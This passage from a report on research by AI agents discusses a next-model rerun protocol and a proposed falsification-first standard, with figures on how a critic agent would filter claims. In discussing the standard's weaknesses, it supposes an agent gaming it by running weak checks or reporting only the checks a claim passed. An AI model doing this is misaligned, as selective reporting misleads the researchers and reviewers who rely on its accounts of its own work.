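The protocol did not detectably increase the number of missed effects. When the researchers planted real differences in the diary data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The wait is also short, with a median of 10.3 days between registration and the next eligible release.

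For research agents, this protects studies in which a model's answers are the data, such as the labels it gives to documents. It helps much less when an agent analyses a fixed dataset. A new model may choose different analyses, but it can still find the same accidental correlation in the dataset.

### Requiring an attempt to refute each finding

Fa and Culjak propose a *falsification-first standard* for claims that rest on an agent's analysis of existing data. Every claim would come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the result. Publishers would require a package that lets others rerun the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Until an experiment confirmed a claim, readers would treat it as a hypothesis.

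The argument is mainly about time. Researchers have always known they should try to refute their own results, but a thorough attempt took time they could have spent on another paper. If an agent can produce an analysis in very little time, it can produce a refutation attempt just as quickly, and researchers have less excuse for leaving it out.

Fa and Culjak did not test the standard, and an agent could meet it without doing anything useful. It could run 20 weak checks and report that the claim passed them all, or run strong checks and report only the ones the claim passed. Having a different agent run the checks removes some of the incentive to do this. But a critic can also reject real effects, as Balani and Panda found when they asked a model for harsh criticism.

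An auditor can measure a critic the same way as a research agent, by giving it a mix of claims known to be true or false. Suppose a critic rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and checks the 45 real effects and 760 false ones that agent B reported in the earlier example. About 40 real effects and 228 false ones would remain. The share of true findings would rise from 6% to 15%, but most of the remaining claims would still be false.
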